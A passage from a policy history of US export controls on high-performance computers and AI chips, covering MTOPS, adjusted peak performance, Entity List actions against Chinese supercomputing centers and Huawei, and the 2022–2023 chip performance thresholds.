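### An advertisement, a game console and a server

Apple made the controls famous with a 1999 television commercial for the Power Mac G4, in which tanks surrounded the computer while a narrator claimed that the US government had classified it as a weapon. James Lewis's *H200* mentions the "dangerous" Mac as a reminder of Washington's attempts to keep fast processors from China.

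The claim was false, because the G4 was a dual-use computer under Commerce Department rules. Apple could ship it to Western Europe or Japan without a license. It was also too slow to need a license for a civilian buyer in China, where the limit had risen to 12,300 MTOPS weeks before the launch. The first G4s had a single processor, and a year later the fastest mass-market processor still rated no more than 4,000 MTOPS. Such a machine could exceed the notification level, then 2,000 MTOPS, in which case Apple would have had to give notice before selling one to a design studio in Beijing. Six months after the launch, the government raised the notification level to 6,500 MTOPS.

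The export controls on the PlayStation 2 were Japanese, not American. Japan's trade ministry imposed them in April 2000, weeks after Sony launched the console at home, classing it as a general-purpose product with possible military uses. Press reports suggested that its graphics hardware could help guide a missile. The ministry was judging what the hardware might do, and no evidence has emerged of a missile that used it. The controls were not a ban, and Sony began selling the console in the United States that October.

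Intel's Itanium, a processor for business servers, had a more direct effect on American rules. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that one Itanium rated 6,500 MTOPS and that a popular server design with 32 of them would rate 190,000, exactly the limit that the Bush administration chose in January 2002. Officials had to justify the change to Congress. According to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. Supercomputer Export Restrictions*, they argued that such computers would flood the market in early 2002 and that other countries would sell them if American companies could not. In August 2002 GAO called for a more thorough analysis, because the justification had focused on whether the computers would be available. The forecast was also poor, as Itanium sales fell far short of early expectations and ordinary PC processors brought the expected speeds to the mass market instead.

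### Many small computers

Even a perfectly chosen limit on individual machines would not cover a cluster of computers that each fell below it. The Cox committee had found clustering in China. In a cluster, a program divides a problem, such as the flow of air over a wing, into blocks. Each computer calculates its own block, sends the results at the edges to the computers handling neighboring blocks, and repeats this many times. Ordinary network cables and free software are enough to start building a cluster.

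On paper, eight computers of 3,500 MTOPS add up to 28,000, the license limit of August 2000, and twenty add up to 70,000. Government and industry experts had already confirmed clusters of about that speed, built from parts anyone could buy. GAO showed two examples of clusters made from such parts, one at Clemson University in South Carolina and one at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a Tier 3 country. It also found an Indian computer facility that advertised its own cluster design while on the Entity List.

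The Defense Science Board (1999), a panel that advises the Pentagon, explained why sellers could not close this gap. Intel alone had more than 50,000 authorized dealers, and companies sold millions of PCs a year, often by mail order or over the internet. The board estimated that clusters could reach from 4,000 to 100,000 MTOPS. It concluded that Washington might still control the most advanced single machines but could not control high-performance computing.

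This went a little too far, because a cluster's total rating overstates what it can do. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found in February 2000 that clusters of readily available parts performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their price. Running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. GAO noted that this mattered less in countries with plenty of cheap skilled labor, such as India and China.

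Some problems are also hard to divide among computers. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, extra computers sit idle most of the time. Battlefield systems that need answers within moments may not run well on clusters either. The Defense Department's program for high-performance computing still wanted to deny such countries traditional supercomputers with very fast memory. Industry experts estimated the whole market for these machines at about 300 a year. Controls on them could still deny a buyer something that a cluster of PCs could not replace, but the MTOPS limits did not single them out because MTOPS did not measure memory speed.

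### A fighter designed on less than a desktop

The best-known example is the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, which engineers reportedly designed on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat this account and credit the Defense Science Board's 1999 report, but the page they cite does not mention the aircraft, so the figure is better treated as anecdotal.

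The anecdote's arithmetic holds for any figure close to 958 MTOPS. A mass-market processor in August 2000 had about three and a half times that speed, and a 2004 desktop had six to twelve times. If speeds doubled every 18 months, common processors would have passed 958 MTOPS around 1997. A finished design needs no more computing as PCs get faster, so a limit set to protect that design loses its purpose within a few years. Raising the limit to keep up with PCs then allows the export of computers powerful enough to produce the design.

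The F-22 example is limited evidence of who can build a fighter, because engineers also need design programs, wind-tunnel data and experience with earlier aircraft. John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary, said in Washington Technology's *Study: Discard Export Controls on Computer Hardware* (2002) that nobody could develop a next-generation fighter with commercial code, so the government should control the military software. American military projects also keep moving to harder problems, such as hiding an aircraft from better radar, which can require much faster computers. The F-22 figure is therefore a poor guide to what a country would need to match the next American fighter.

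### Three reviews against MTOPS

Between December 2000 and April 2001 three bodies recommended dropping MTOPS. They agreed about its faults but not about what should follow.

GAO called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines. It also criticized the government's reasons for the 2000 increases. Its auditors counted 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the August increase released. The President's report to Congress mentioned only 22 applications and did not explain how any of them would affect American security if another country ran it. The Defense Department answered that military uses of computers were "almost ubiquitous" and that the examples were only illustrations. GAO wanted a panel of experts to examine alternatives and the Defense Department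 to consider what countermeasures it needed if rivals obtained the computing power anyway. The Commerce and Defense departments replied that they were already studying the matter, but gave GAO no documents to show it.

The Defense Science Board returned to the subject in February 2001 and judged controls on software more workable than limits based on MTOPS. In April a 28-member commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute that Hamre led, went furthest, arguing that no single number could measure a system's performance and recommending an end to the remaining Cold War controls on dual-use computer hardware. It proposed that the Defense Department protect military programs and databases instead.

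Moving the controls from hardware to software would have removed many restrictions without adding much protection. Most of the officials and company representatives GAO spoke to thought that classification, export rules or commercial secrecy already protected the software worth protecting, and that nobody could control the rest. For example, anyone could download the Linux operating system for free.

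GAO listed other possible replacements. One would require a license for computers with more than a set number of processors, perhaps eight. Faster chips would not force a change in this limit, but experts could not agree on what counts as one processor. Another would use Linpack, a standard test that times a computer as it solves a large set of equations. However, results change with the operating system, and manufacturers could design machines around the test. A third would require a license only for computers fast enough to rank among the world's 500 fastest. The ranking is updated as computers get faster and anyone can check it, but it would tie the limit to the market and not to any military use.

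None of these ideas solved clustering. Defense Secretary William Cohen told members of Congress in a January 2001 letter that his department had looked hard for another way to control hardware and concluded that "no alternative approach is feasible". The letter appears in CCRE's *What Experts Are Saying About Export Controls & National Security*, a page of quotations that a computer industry coalition chose to support looser rules. Cohen's view still carries weight because his department usually had the strongest reason to want controls.

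Defenders of MTOPS argued that it gave exporters and officials one scale for every type of computer, that the government could raise the limits as technology advanced, and that a flawed measure was better than none. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 to keep the 1997 statute's duties on computer exports. Trade figures provided some support for keeping the controls. American exports of computers and components to China came to $780 million in 2004, 3 percent of all American exports of these goods, and applications for computer-related licenses for China came to $35 million in fiscal 2004. But few computers still needed a license by then, so the figures show that the remaining controls cost little without showing that the limits of the 1990s would have.

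### Releasing microprocessors

In January 2003, before it replaced MTOPS, the US government removed most controls on general-purpose microprocessors, following a change that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed in 2002. Phones, handheld organizers, PCs, and military navigation and guidance systems all used these chips. From then on, a microprocessor above 6,500 MTOPS needed a license because of its speed only if it was going to a country that the United States had designated a supporter of terrorism.

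The same rule required companies to get a license to send these microprocessors to military users, or for military purposes, in China, Russia and other former Soviet republics. Civilian sales there did not need one. Officials had stopped trying to keep mass-market chips out of a country and instead relied on sellers to know their customers, the kind of check that had failed with the Russian laboratories. Chips also pass through more hands than supercomputers, so sellers are less likely to know who will finally use them.

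Complete computers followed in December 2003. According to BIS's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), sellers could now export machines of up to 190,000 MTOPS without a license to any country except embargoed and sanctioned destinations. They no longer had to meet the conditions of a license exception for these sales.

### Adjusted peak performance

In December 2005 the Wassenaar members unanimously accepted a new measure that the United States and Japan had proposed. BIS put it into American rules on April 24, 2006, with *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Adjusted peak performance (APP) is a weighted sum over a computer's processors:

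APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate, which is its clock rate multiplied by the number of floating-point additions and multiplications it can complete per cycle on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of adjusted operations per second. BIS's control list for computers, *Category 4*, set the limit at 0.75 WT.

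BIS's guide includes several worked examples. A processor core made by AMD, an American chip company, runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completes two operations per cycle, for a peak of 5.2 billion operations per second, or 0.0052 teraflops. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT. A server with four such cores rates 0.00624 WT. The guide uses the same method for two Cray supercomputers, one with AMD processors and one with Cray's own vector processors.

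| Machine | Peak rate per processor (teraflops) | Weight | Processors counted | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of four-core AMD servers linked by Ethernet | 0.0052 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.006 |
| Cray XT3 with AMD processors | 0.0052 | 0.3 | 1,024 | 1.6 |
| Cray X1E with vector processors | 0.018 | 0.9 | 1,024 | 16.6 |

A Cray XT3 passes the 0.75 limit with 481 processors, and an X1E passes it with 47. The Ethernet cluster never passes it, because BIS rates a cluster on an industry-standard network as if it were only its single fastest computer. A thousand of the AMD servers would have a combined peak of almost 21 teraflops but an official rating more than a hundred times below the limit. Only clusters that use a manufacturer's special high-speed network count as one machine. BIS described this rule as consistent with its practice under MTOPS, so the new measure did not solve the clustering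 problem.

The formula also favored mass-market processors in other ways. The lower weight cut their rating by 70 percent, while a vector processor lost only 10 percent. The formula excluded the 32-bit calculations that had raised the MTOPS ratings of home computers, and those computers' multimedia circuits were too small to qualify as vector processors. BIS said it chose the weights because CTP had seriously overstated the performance of computers built from ordinary processors, since vector machines delivered a larger share of their peak speed on the programs that mattered.

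Companies that sold ordinary processors gained from this change, and the advisory committee that developed the formula included industry representatives. But lobbying alone is a poor explanation, because Japan co-sponsored the proposal and Japanese firms made vector supercomputers, which received the heavier weight. Critics of an earlier plan to measure computers in teraflops had a better objection, that it would replace one measure of relative speed with another. APP still leaves out memory, and the weights make up for this only roughly, by assigning one average to all ordinary processors and another to all vector processors. APP was more practical because exporters could usually calculate it from published specifications. CTP sometimes required a manufacturer's confidential design details, and even then experts disagreed about the answer.

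Changing the unit also loosened the controls. A first-generation Itanium ran at 800 million cycles per second and completed up to four 64-bit operations per cycle, so a server with 32 of them would rate about 0.03 WT. The 2002 limit was based on similar servers. The new limit was about 24 times higher, whereas hardware that doubles in speed every 18 months improves only six- or sevenfold in four years.

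APP is still in use for general-purpose computers. AMD (2026) publishes the values for its server processors so that exporters can look them up.

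## Controls aimed at named companies, 2006 to 2021

After 2006 the government kept raising the APP limit on complete computers, and most commercial machines stayed well below it. Over the same period, it expanded controls on specific buyers. By 2021 BIS had applied these controls to Chinese supercomputing centers, chip designers and Huawei, and had extended them to chips that factories in Taiwan made for Huawei.

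### The APP limit from 0.75 to 12.5

The Wassenaar members agreed on each increase, and BIS then changed the American rules to match. BIS raised the limit in 2011, and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) raised it again. In September 2016, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised it from 8.0 to 12.5 weighted teraflops (WT), almost 17 times the 2006 figure. Ordinary processors carry a weight of 0.3, so a computer built from them now reached the limit at a peak of about 42 teraflops, up from 2.5 in 2006, while a good desktop computer of 2016 peaked at well under one.

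If speeds doubled every 18 months, hardware became about 120 times faster from 2006 to 2016, so the limit fell behind. Few exporters noticed, because the 2006 limit was so generous. Congress had also cut the waiting period for raising the limit from six months to 60 days. The President reported the 2016 change on June 1, and it took effect on September 20.

The APP limit did little to stop a buyer who could assemble a supercomputer from parts. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, built Tianhe-2 this way, and it ranked as the world's fastest computer from 2013 to 2016. It contained about 80,000 Intel processors, each far below the limit. Since 2003, civilian buyers in China had needed no license for such chips. Tianhe-2 ran at 34 petaflops (34,000 teraflops) on the Linpack test, about 800 times the speed at which a computer built from ordinary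 processors reached even the 2016 limit.

### The processors Intel could not ship

In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel by is-informed letter that it needed a license to send processors to certain Chinese supercomputer projects, including a planned upgrade of Tianhe-2. Intel applied, and the department refused. The refusal became public in April 2015.

BIS had already restricted every other seller on February 18, 2015, when *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) added NUDT and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. BIS found that NUDT had built Tianhe-2 and the earlier Tianhe-1A with American processors, circuit boards and coprocessors, which take over heavy arithmetic from a computer's main processors. It wrote that both machines were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities", a legal category that includes research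 and design as well as testing.

BIS published no evidence for this belief and did not mention Intel. The concern was plausible because China had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996. But university scientists and weapons designers can use the same machine at a national center, and outsiders cannot see who is using it.

The listing covered everything subject to the EAR and allowed no license exceptions. The university needed a license for an Intel server processor that a civilian company in the same city, Changsha, could still import freely. Officials were to review applications for the four Chinese organizations case by case. The same rule listed seven people and companies in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates for supporting the Haqqani Network, a terrorist group, and set a presumption of denial for them.

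### Sunway TaihuLight

Sixteen months after the listing, a different Chinese machine took first place in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. Sunway TaihuLight, at the national center in Wuxi, reached 93 petaflops on Linpack, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2016). Its 40,960 processors were all SW26010s, a chip designed and made in China. Shepard (2016), in *World's Fastest Supercomputer is Energy Efficient*, reported that it drew 15.3 megawatts, less than Tianhe-2's 17.8.

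TaihuLight had very little memory for its size, with 1.31 petabytes for more than 10 million processor cores, or about 123 megabytes per core. Its ranking did not reflect this weakness because the Linpack test puts light demands on memory. TaihuLight therefore performed relatively better on Linpack than on many scientific programs.

China was building its own supercomputer processors before Washington refused it Intel's chips. TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93 Petaflop Machine* traces TaihuLight to Sunway BlueLight, which the same developer, the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology, installed in Jinan in 2011. BlueLight already used the third generation of ShenWei, a Chinese processor family. Each of its chips peaked at about 140 billion operations per second, against roughly 3 trillion for TaihuLight's SW26010. insideHPC's *China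 Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016) reports that the new processor technology was announced at a conference in 2015, less than a year after Commerce's notice to Intel. Engineers could hardly have designed a 260-core chip from scratch in that time.

TaihuLight also came from a different organization than the one BIS had cut off. The refusal may have brought more money and political support to the Chinese program, which had already begun.

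NUDT's own machine is better evidence of the refusal's effect. The university designed a replacement coprocessor, the Matrix-2000, and in June 2018 the upgraded Tianhe-2 appeared in the ranking at 61 petaflops, roughly three years later than planned. The United States had delayed one machine and given a Chinese laboratory a reason to develop a substitute for an American product. Nobody outside China can measure whether the refusal slowed any work on nuclear weapons, which was its stated purpose.

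### The Export Control Reform Act of 2018

The Export Administration Act of 1979, the law behind the EAR, expired for the last time in August 2001, more than 13 years before BIS listed NUDT. Presidents kept the regulations in force by renewing a declaration of national emergency every year. The Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on August 13, 2018 as part of the annual defense act, replaced this arrangement with permanent authority. All existing rules, licenses and listings stayed valid.

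The act also exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and take comments before issuing it. In 2015 BIS had to invoke an exception for military and foreign affairs to skip that step, and it argued that advance notice would let its targets stock up or invent new names. Since 2018 it has only had to cite the act.

Besides setting procedures, the act includes a statement of policy that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Controls on supercomputers had rested on particular dangers, such as a warhead design or a broken code. Leadership is relative, so a rival's progress in civilian technology can count as a security problem even if nobody can name the weapon it would improve. Opponents of controls can cite the same statement, because it adds that leadership depends on American companies being competitive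 abroad and directs officials to keep evaluating how controls affect those companies.

A separate section orders the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and to control their export. Congress defined neither term. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would stop the technology from spreading. They must also invite public comment. The Commerce Department must then require a license for exports of any technology they identify, at least to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo such as the one on China.

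BIS carried out this mandate slowly. In November 2018 it asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including AI and quantum computing. Its first controls under the mandate, issued in May 2019 in *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2019), were ones the Wassenaar members had already agreed to in 2018. It did not ask for comments on foundational technologies until August 2020. Listing a company was quicker, and BIS did it much more often.

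### Sugon and the race to exascale

In June 2019 BIS added five more Chinese supercomputing organizations to its Entity List. The best known was Sugon, a large maker of servers and supercomputers. Another was the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which designed TaihuLight's main chips, according to *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

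BIS noted that Sugon, the Wuxi institute and NUDT were leading China's work on exascale computers, which perform a billion billion calculations per second, about eight times TaihuLight's peak. Sugon had publicly acknowledged that its computers had military users, and a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff owned the Wuxi institute. In 2015 BIS had cited two existing machines and a suspected nuclear use. Now it also cited the three organizations' leading role in a national program, which was much closer to the 2018 act's concern with leadership.

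The other three organizations were on the list because of their ownership. Sugon was the majority owner of Higon, a chip company with stakes in two Chengdu firms. CGTN reports that Higon had set up two companies with AMD. One of the Chengdu firms designed x86 server processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. The listing probably hurt these firms more than it hurt the Wuxi institute, because they relied on American technology and the institute already had its own processors.

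BIS also found that NUDT had been buying goods as Hunan Guofang Keji University (*guofang keji* is Chinese for "defense technology"), from four addresses. Neither the name nor the addresses were in its 2015 entry, so a seller who checked that entry word for word would have found no match. BIS added the name and addresses and changed the review policy for NUDT from case-by-case to a presumption of denial.

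### Huawei

Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, had been on the Entity List since May 16, 2019. BIS listed it over alleged sanctions violations rather than computing speed or nuclear weapons. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites a New York indictment that charged Huawei with 13 counts, including supplying goods and banking services from the United States to Iran without a license and obstructing the officials who enforce sanctions.

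When BIS listed Huawei, it also listed 68 of the company's foreign affiliates in 26 destinations, reasoning that Huawei would otherwise buy through them. It added 46 more that August and 38 a year later, bringing the total to 153, including the parent. Sellers needed a license to supply any of them with anything subject to the EAR, and applications faced a presumption of denial.

Cutting off a supplier of that size also threatened its customers. Within days BIS issued a temporary general license that let companies keep existing networks and phones running, and extended it several times. American rural carriers needed it most. Their trade association said that as many as a quarter of them were using Huawei equipment. BIS let the license expire in August 2020 but permanently kept the part that allowed research on security flaws and their disclosure, because unpatched Huawei phones would have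 endangered everyone on the same networks.

### A chip designed in China and made in Taiwan

Huawei kept its most important source of chips after the 2019 listing. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed processors in China, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactured them in Taiwan. These chips generally contained too little controlled American material to be subject to the EAR. The foreign direct product rule already existed, but it covered only certain categories, such as items controlled for national security reasons, and only for certain destinations.

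In May 2020 BIS wrote a new version for Huawei alone. It worked as follows:

1. HiSilicon's engineers design a phone chip with electronic design automation software, which turns a plan for a circuit into the patterns a factory prints on silicon. The software is American or derives from American technology.
2. The design is a direct product of that software, so it is subject to the EAR even though a Chinese team created it in Shenzhen.
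3. Huawei orders the chip from a foundry in Taiwan. Some of the foundry's essential equipment is itself a direct product of specified American technology or software.
4. A chip that the foundry makes on this equipment from Huawei's design is subject to the EAR, even if it contains no American part. This holds whether or not the design itself is.
5. The foundry knows the chip is going to Huawei, which has a special footnote in its Entity List entry. The foundry therefore needs a US license to deliver it, and officials will normally refuse.

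Foundries could still deliver chips they had begun making before May 15, as long as they shipped them before September 14.

The May rule covered a chip only if Huawei or a listed affiliate had designed it. Huawei could still buy a standard chip designed by another company, even if the same foundry made it on the same machines. Commenters pointed this out, and on August 17 BIS dropped the condition. Under *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), the control applies "no matter from whose design" the foundry works, if the chip will go into something Huawei makes or buys or if Huawei is a party to the sale. White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions* quotes the State Department's explanation that the change would stop Huawei from getting around the law with off-the-shelf chips.

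| Chip made in Taiwan on US-derived equipment | Before May 15, 2020 | From May 15 | From August 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's design, sold to Huawei | Generally no license | License | License |
| Another company's standard chip, sold to Huawei | Generally no license | Generally no license | License |
| The same standard chip, sold to a buyer with no link to Huawei | Generally no license | Generally no license | Generally no license |

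The last two rows concern physically identical chips, so an exporter cannot determine which rule applies by measuring the product. Companies complained about this, and one asked how it could investigate the supply chains of its customers and suppliers so deeply. BIS referred to its existing guidance on knowing one's customer.

An industry association asked BIS to exempt simple chips made with methods that had been on the market since 2011 or earlier. BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction. However, it would consider license applications case by case for chips that could support only 4G or older networks, while the presumption of denial remained for 5G. In November 2020 the American chip designer Qualcomm received a license to sell Huawei 4G chips.

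Another commenter raised the old argument about foreign availability, writing that if the aim was to stop Huawei designing its own chips, BIS should let American firms sell it ordinary chips that it could easily buy elsewhere. BIS answered that it meant to treat American and foreign-made goods alike. This was a reasonable answer to the complaint that foreign sellers had an advantage, since the new rule restricted them too, but it held only as long as foundries needed American tools.

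TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, and Huawei's revenue fell by about 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold Honor. No earlier control on computing had done comparable damage to a company of Huawei's size.

### Phytium and four more centers

BIS targeted supercomputing again in April 2021, when it added seven Chinese organizations to the Entity List (Federal Register, 2021). They were the national supercomputing centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, two chip organizations in the Sunway and Shanghai design network, and the processor designer Tianjin Phytium Information Technology. The Commerce Department said they were involved in building supercomputers for China's military or its weapons programs. The list now included centers whose best-known machines, BlueLight in Jinan and TaihuLight in Wuxi, did not run on American processors.

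Phytium was more exposed because it relied on TSMC to make its chips. But the 2020 product rule applied only to Huawei and its affiliates, so a Phytium chip from Taiwan was not automatically subject to the EAR, even if TSMC made it on the same American equipment as Huawei's chips. BIS did not write a product rule for Chinese supercomputers until October 2022.

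## Limits on the chip itself, 2022 and 2023

On October 7, 2022, BIS released a rule that covered foreign-made parts for Chinese supercomputers for the first time. The rule's larger change was to require a license to send an advanced AI chip to anyone in China. Since 2015, the strictest American controls on computing had applied to named buyers such as NUDT and Huawei.

Nvidia and AMD already had a rough idea of what the rule would restrict. They had received notices in late August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). These were is-informed letters, like the one Intel received in 2014. Nvidia told investors that its letter covered the A100, then its main AI chip, and the upcoming H100. The October rule extended the restriction to every seller, and the chip limits took effect two weeks later.

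### A larger lead

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Advisor, had announced a change of aim in a speech on September 16, 2022. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals, and that this no longer suited the times. In technologies such as advanced chips, he said, the country should keep "as large a lead as possible". He described the method as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies.

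In the 1990s, officials raised the limits on computers as ordinary hardware improved, which kept foreign buyers roughly the same distance behind. If the aim is instead the largest possible lead, officials can leave a limit unchanged while American chips get faster, so the gap widens every year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave more specific reasons for the controls. China was close to building exascale supercomputers and had said it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. BIS wrote that the Chinese military used such systems to speed up its decisions, run electronic warfare equipment and improve calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also wrote that the Chinese authorities used AI to monitor citizens.

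BIS also argued that sellers could no longer tell harmless Chinese buyers from dangerous ones. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China was removing the barriers between civilian research and the defense industry. The 1996 rules had left sellers to decide which buyers were military, and American computers had ended up in weapons laboratories. A limit for the whole country avoids that problem, but it restricts hospitals and game companies as much as weapons laboratories.

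### The chip test of October 2022

The existing measure of computer speed, APP, was of little use for AI chips because it counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. Training an AI model mostly means multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, which doesn't need that much precision, so AI chips save time by using 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

The new entry 3A090 therefore counted operations of every length and gave longer ones more weight. A chip needed a license if it met two conditions:

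1. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
2. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and all its connections. Traffic to and from its working memory did not count.

A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020, is specified at 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers, which comes to 4,992. Its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second. BIS had in effect set the limit just below the A100's performance.

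The second condition concerned how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. A large AI model needs thousands of chips, which each do part of the calculation and send their results to the others. Chips may sit idle while the data travels. The condition also exempted fast chips that were not designed to work in large groups. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that went on sale five days after the rule, scored about 5,285 on the first test. It needed no license because it had no fast link to other chips and moved data at only 64 gigabytes per second.

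A matching entry, 4A090, covered any computer containing a controlled chip. A commenter objected that this could control a civilian product because of a single part. BIS kept the entry because without it a seller could avoid the chip limit by putting the chip inside a larger product. BIS confirmed, however, that the entry covers only general-purpose computers and not, for example, DNA sequencing machines.

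BIS reviewed nearly all applications under a presumption of denial and allowed few license exceptions, mainly for repairs, software updates and the US government's own shipments. It expected the new entries to bring about 1,600 more applications a year, but acknowledged in 2023 that it had received fewer.

The limits also applied to chips made abroad. Under a new version of the foreign direct product rule, a foundry in Taiwan using American-derived equipment needed a license to send a chip above the limits to China, even if a Chinese company had designed it. A separate version covered 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including NUDT, Sugon, Phytium and several AI companies. It applied regardless of the foreign-made item's speed, which closed the gap that had allowed Phytium to buy from TSMC.

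### What counts as a supercomputer

The third part of the rule was an end-use control. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can theoretically perform 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. Equipment six and a half feet high covering a floor 80 feet square would fill that volume. Sunway TaihuLight, with a theoretical peak of 125 petaflops, exceeds the 64-bit performance threshold.

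By Nvidia's figures, an H100 can perform about 34 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers and 67 trillion on 32-bit numbers. By either measure, about 3,000 H100s or a little over 10,000 A100s count as a supercomputer under the export controls.

A seller who knew that a chip or computer would go into such a supercomputer in China needed a license even if the item was far below the limits in 3A090. The end-use control covered ordinary microprocessors, including any with a clock rate above 25 MHz, a speed personal computers had passed by the early 1990s. It also covered parts for running, maintaining and repairing a supercomputer. No license exceptions applied, and officials normally refused applications.

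One commenter complained that this could stop the sale of a standard laptop if somebody used it in a supercomputer. Another pointed out that a Chinese owner could buy a smaller machine and later upgrade it past 100 petaflops without telling the seller. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) answered that it did not expect sellers to collect statements from every computer user in China, and that it would add more supercomputer operators to the Entity List. Inspectors had faced the same upgrade problem in the 1990s, when they could seldom tell whether an owner had added processors.

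The supercomputer definition dealt with clusters better than APP, which ignored ordinary Ethernet links between servers. BIS explained that a supercomputer normally has thousands of processor cores working in one place over a fast connection, such as Ethernet. Computers joined over long distances by the internet do not count.

The definition is weak because it describes a large commercial AI data center just as well as a national laboratory. In October 2023 BIS asked the public whether ordinary data centers would increasingly meet the definition, and how to focus the rule on machines that serve foreign governments.

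### The A800 and the H800

Under the October 2022 test, a chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so a designer could avoid the requirement by changing one number. Nvidia lowered the transfer speed, introducing the A800 for China in November 2022 and the H800 in March 2023. The table uses Nvidia's specifications. Its transfer speeds add the links between chips to the connection with the host server, because the rule counted both.

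| Chip | Bits × trillions of operations per second (limit 4,800) | Total transfer speed in gigabytes per second (limit 600) | License for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 528 | No |

The H800 kept all of the H100's speed on the short numbers that AI uses, which was more than three times the limit. Nvidia reduced the speed of the links between chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. It also cut 64-bit arithmetic to about 1 trillion operations per second, which made the chip nearly useless for simulating physics but hardly affected its AI performance.

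Chinese designers could make the same adjustment. According to press reports in late 2022, Biren, which relied on TSMC to make its chips, had lowered the stated transfer speed of its main product from 640 to 576 gigabytes per second.

Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate by sending less data or by scheduling transfers so that chips keep calculating while data moves. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers wrote low-level code to manage the traffic between chips, and V3 came close to the leading American models of the time on standard tests.

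BIS had reached a similar judgment more than a year before, when it revised the rule in October 2023 and wrote that it had learned of additional chips that offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The H800 complied with the 2022 rule, but the rule's test was flawed because it treated a fast chip with slower links as harmless.

### Total processing performance and density

BIS released the new rule on October 17, 2023, with an effective date of November 17. On October 23, an is-informed letter to Nvidia applied the new limits to the company's most powerful data center chips immediately.

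The revised 3A090 has no transfer speed condition, although BIS told one commenter in the published rule that it was keeping the parameter. Transfer speed appears only in 3A991, which covers much weaker chips that need a license for few destinations. BIS didn't give a separate reason for dropping the condition from 3A090, but its remark about nearly comparable chips probably explains the change.

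Two measures now decide whether a chip is controlled. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is a tidier version of the 2022 calculation:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because chipmakers' data sheets count each step as two operations. Commenters had complained that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation", so two engineers could get different results for the same chip. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

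Chipmakers also advertise higher speeds for tables full of zeros, which a chip can skip, but BIS excludes this gain. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers with zeros skipped. BIS counts half of that, 989.5 trillion, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832.

The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

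A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The density calculation counts only die area made with non-planar transistors, the raised, three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips. A maker therefore can't lower a chip's density by attaching a large piece of cheap silicon from an older factory.

The two measures divide data center chips into bands:

| Band | TPP | Performance density |
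|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
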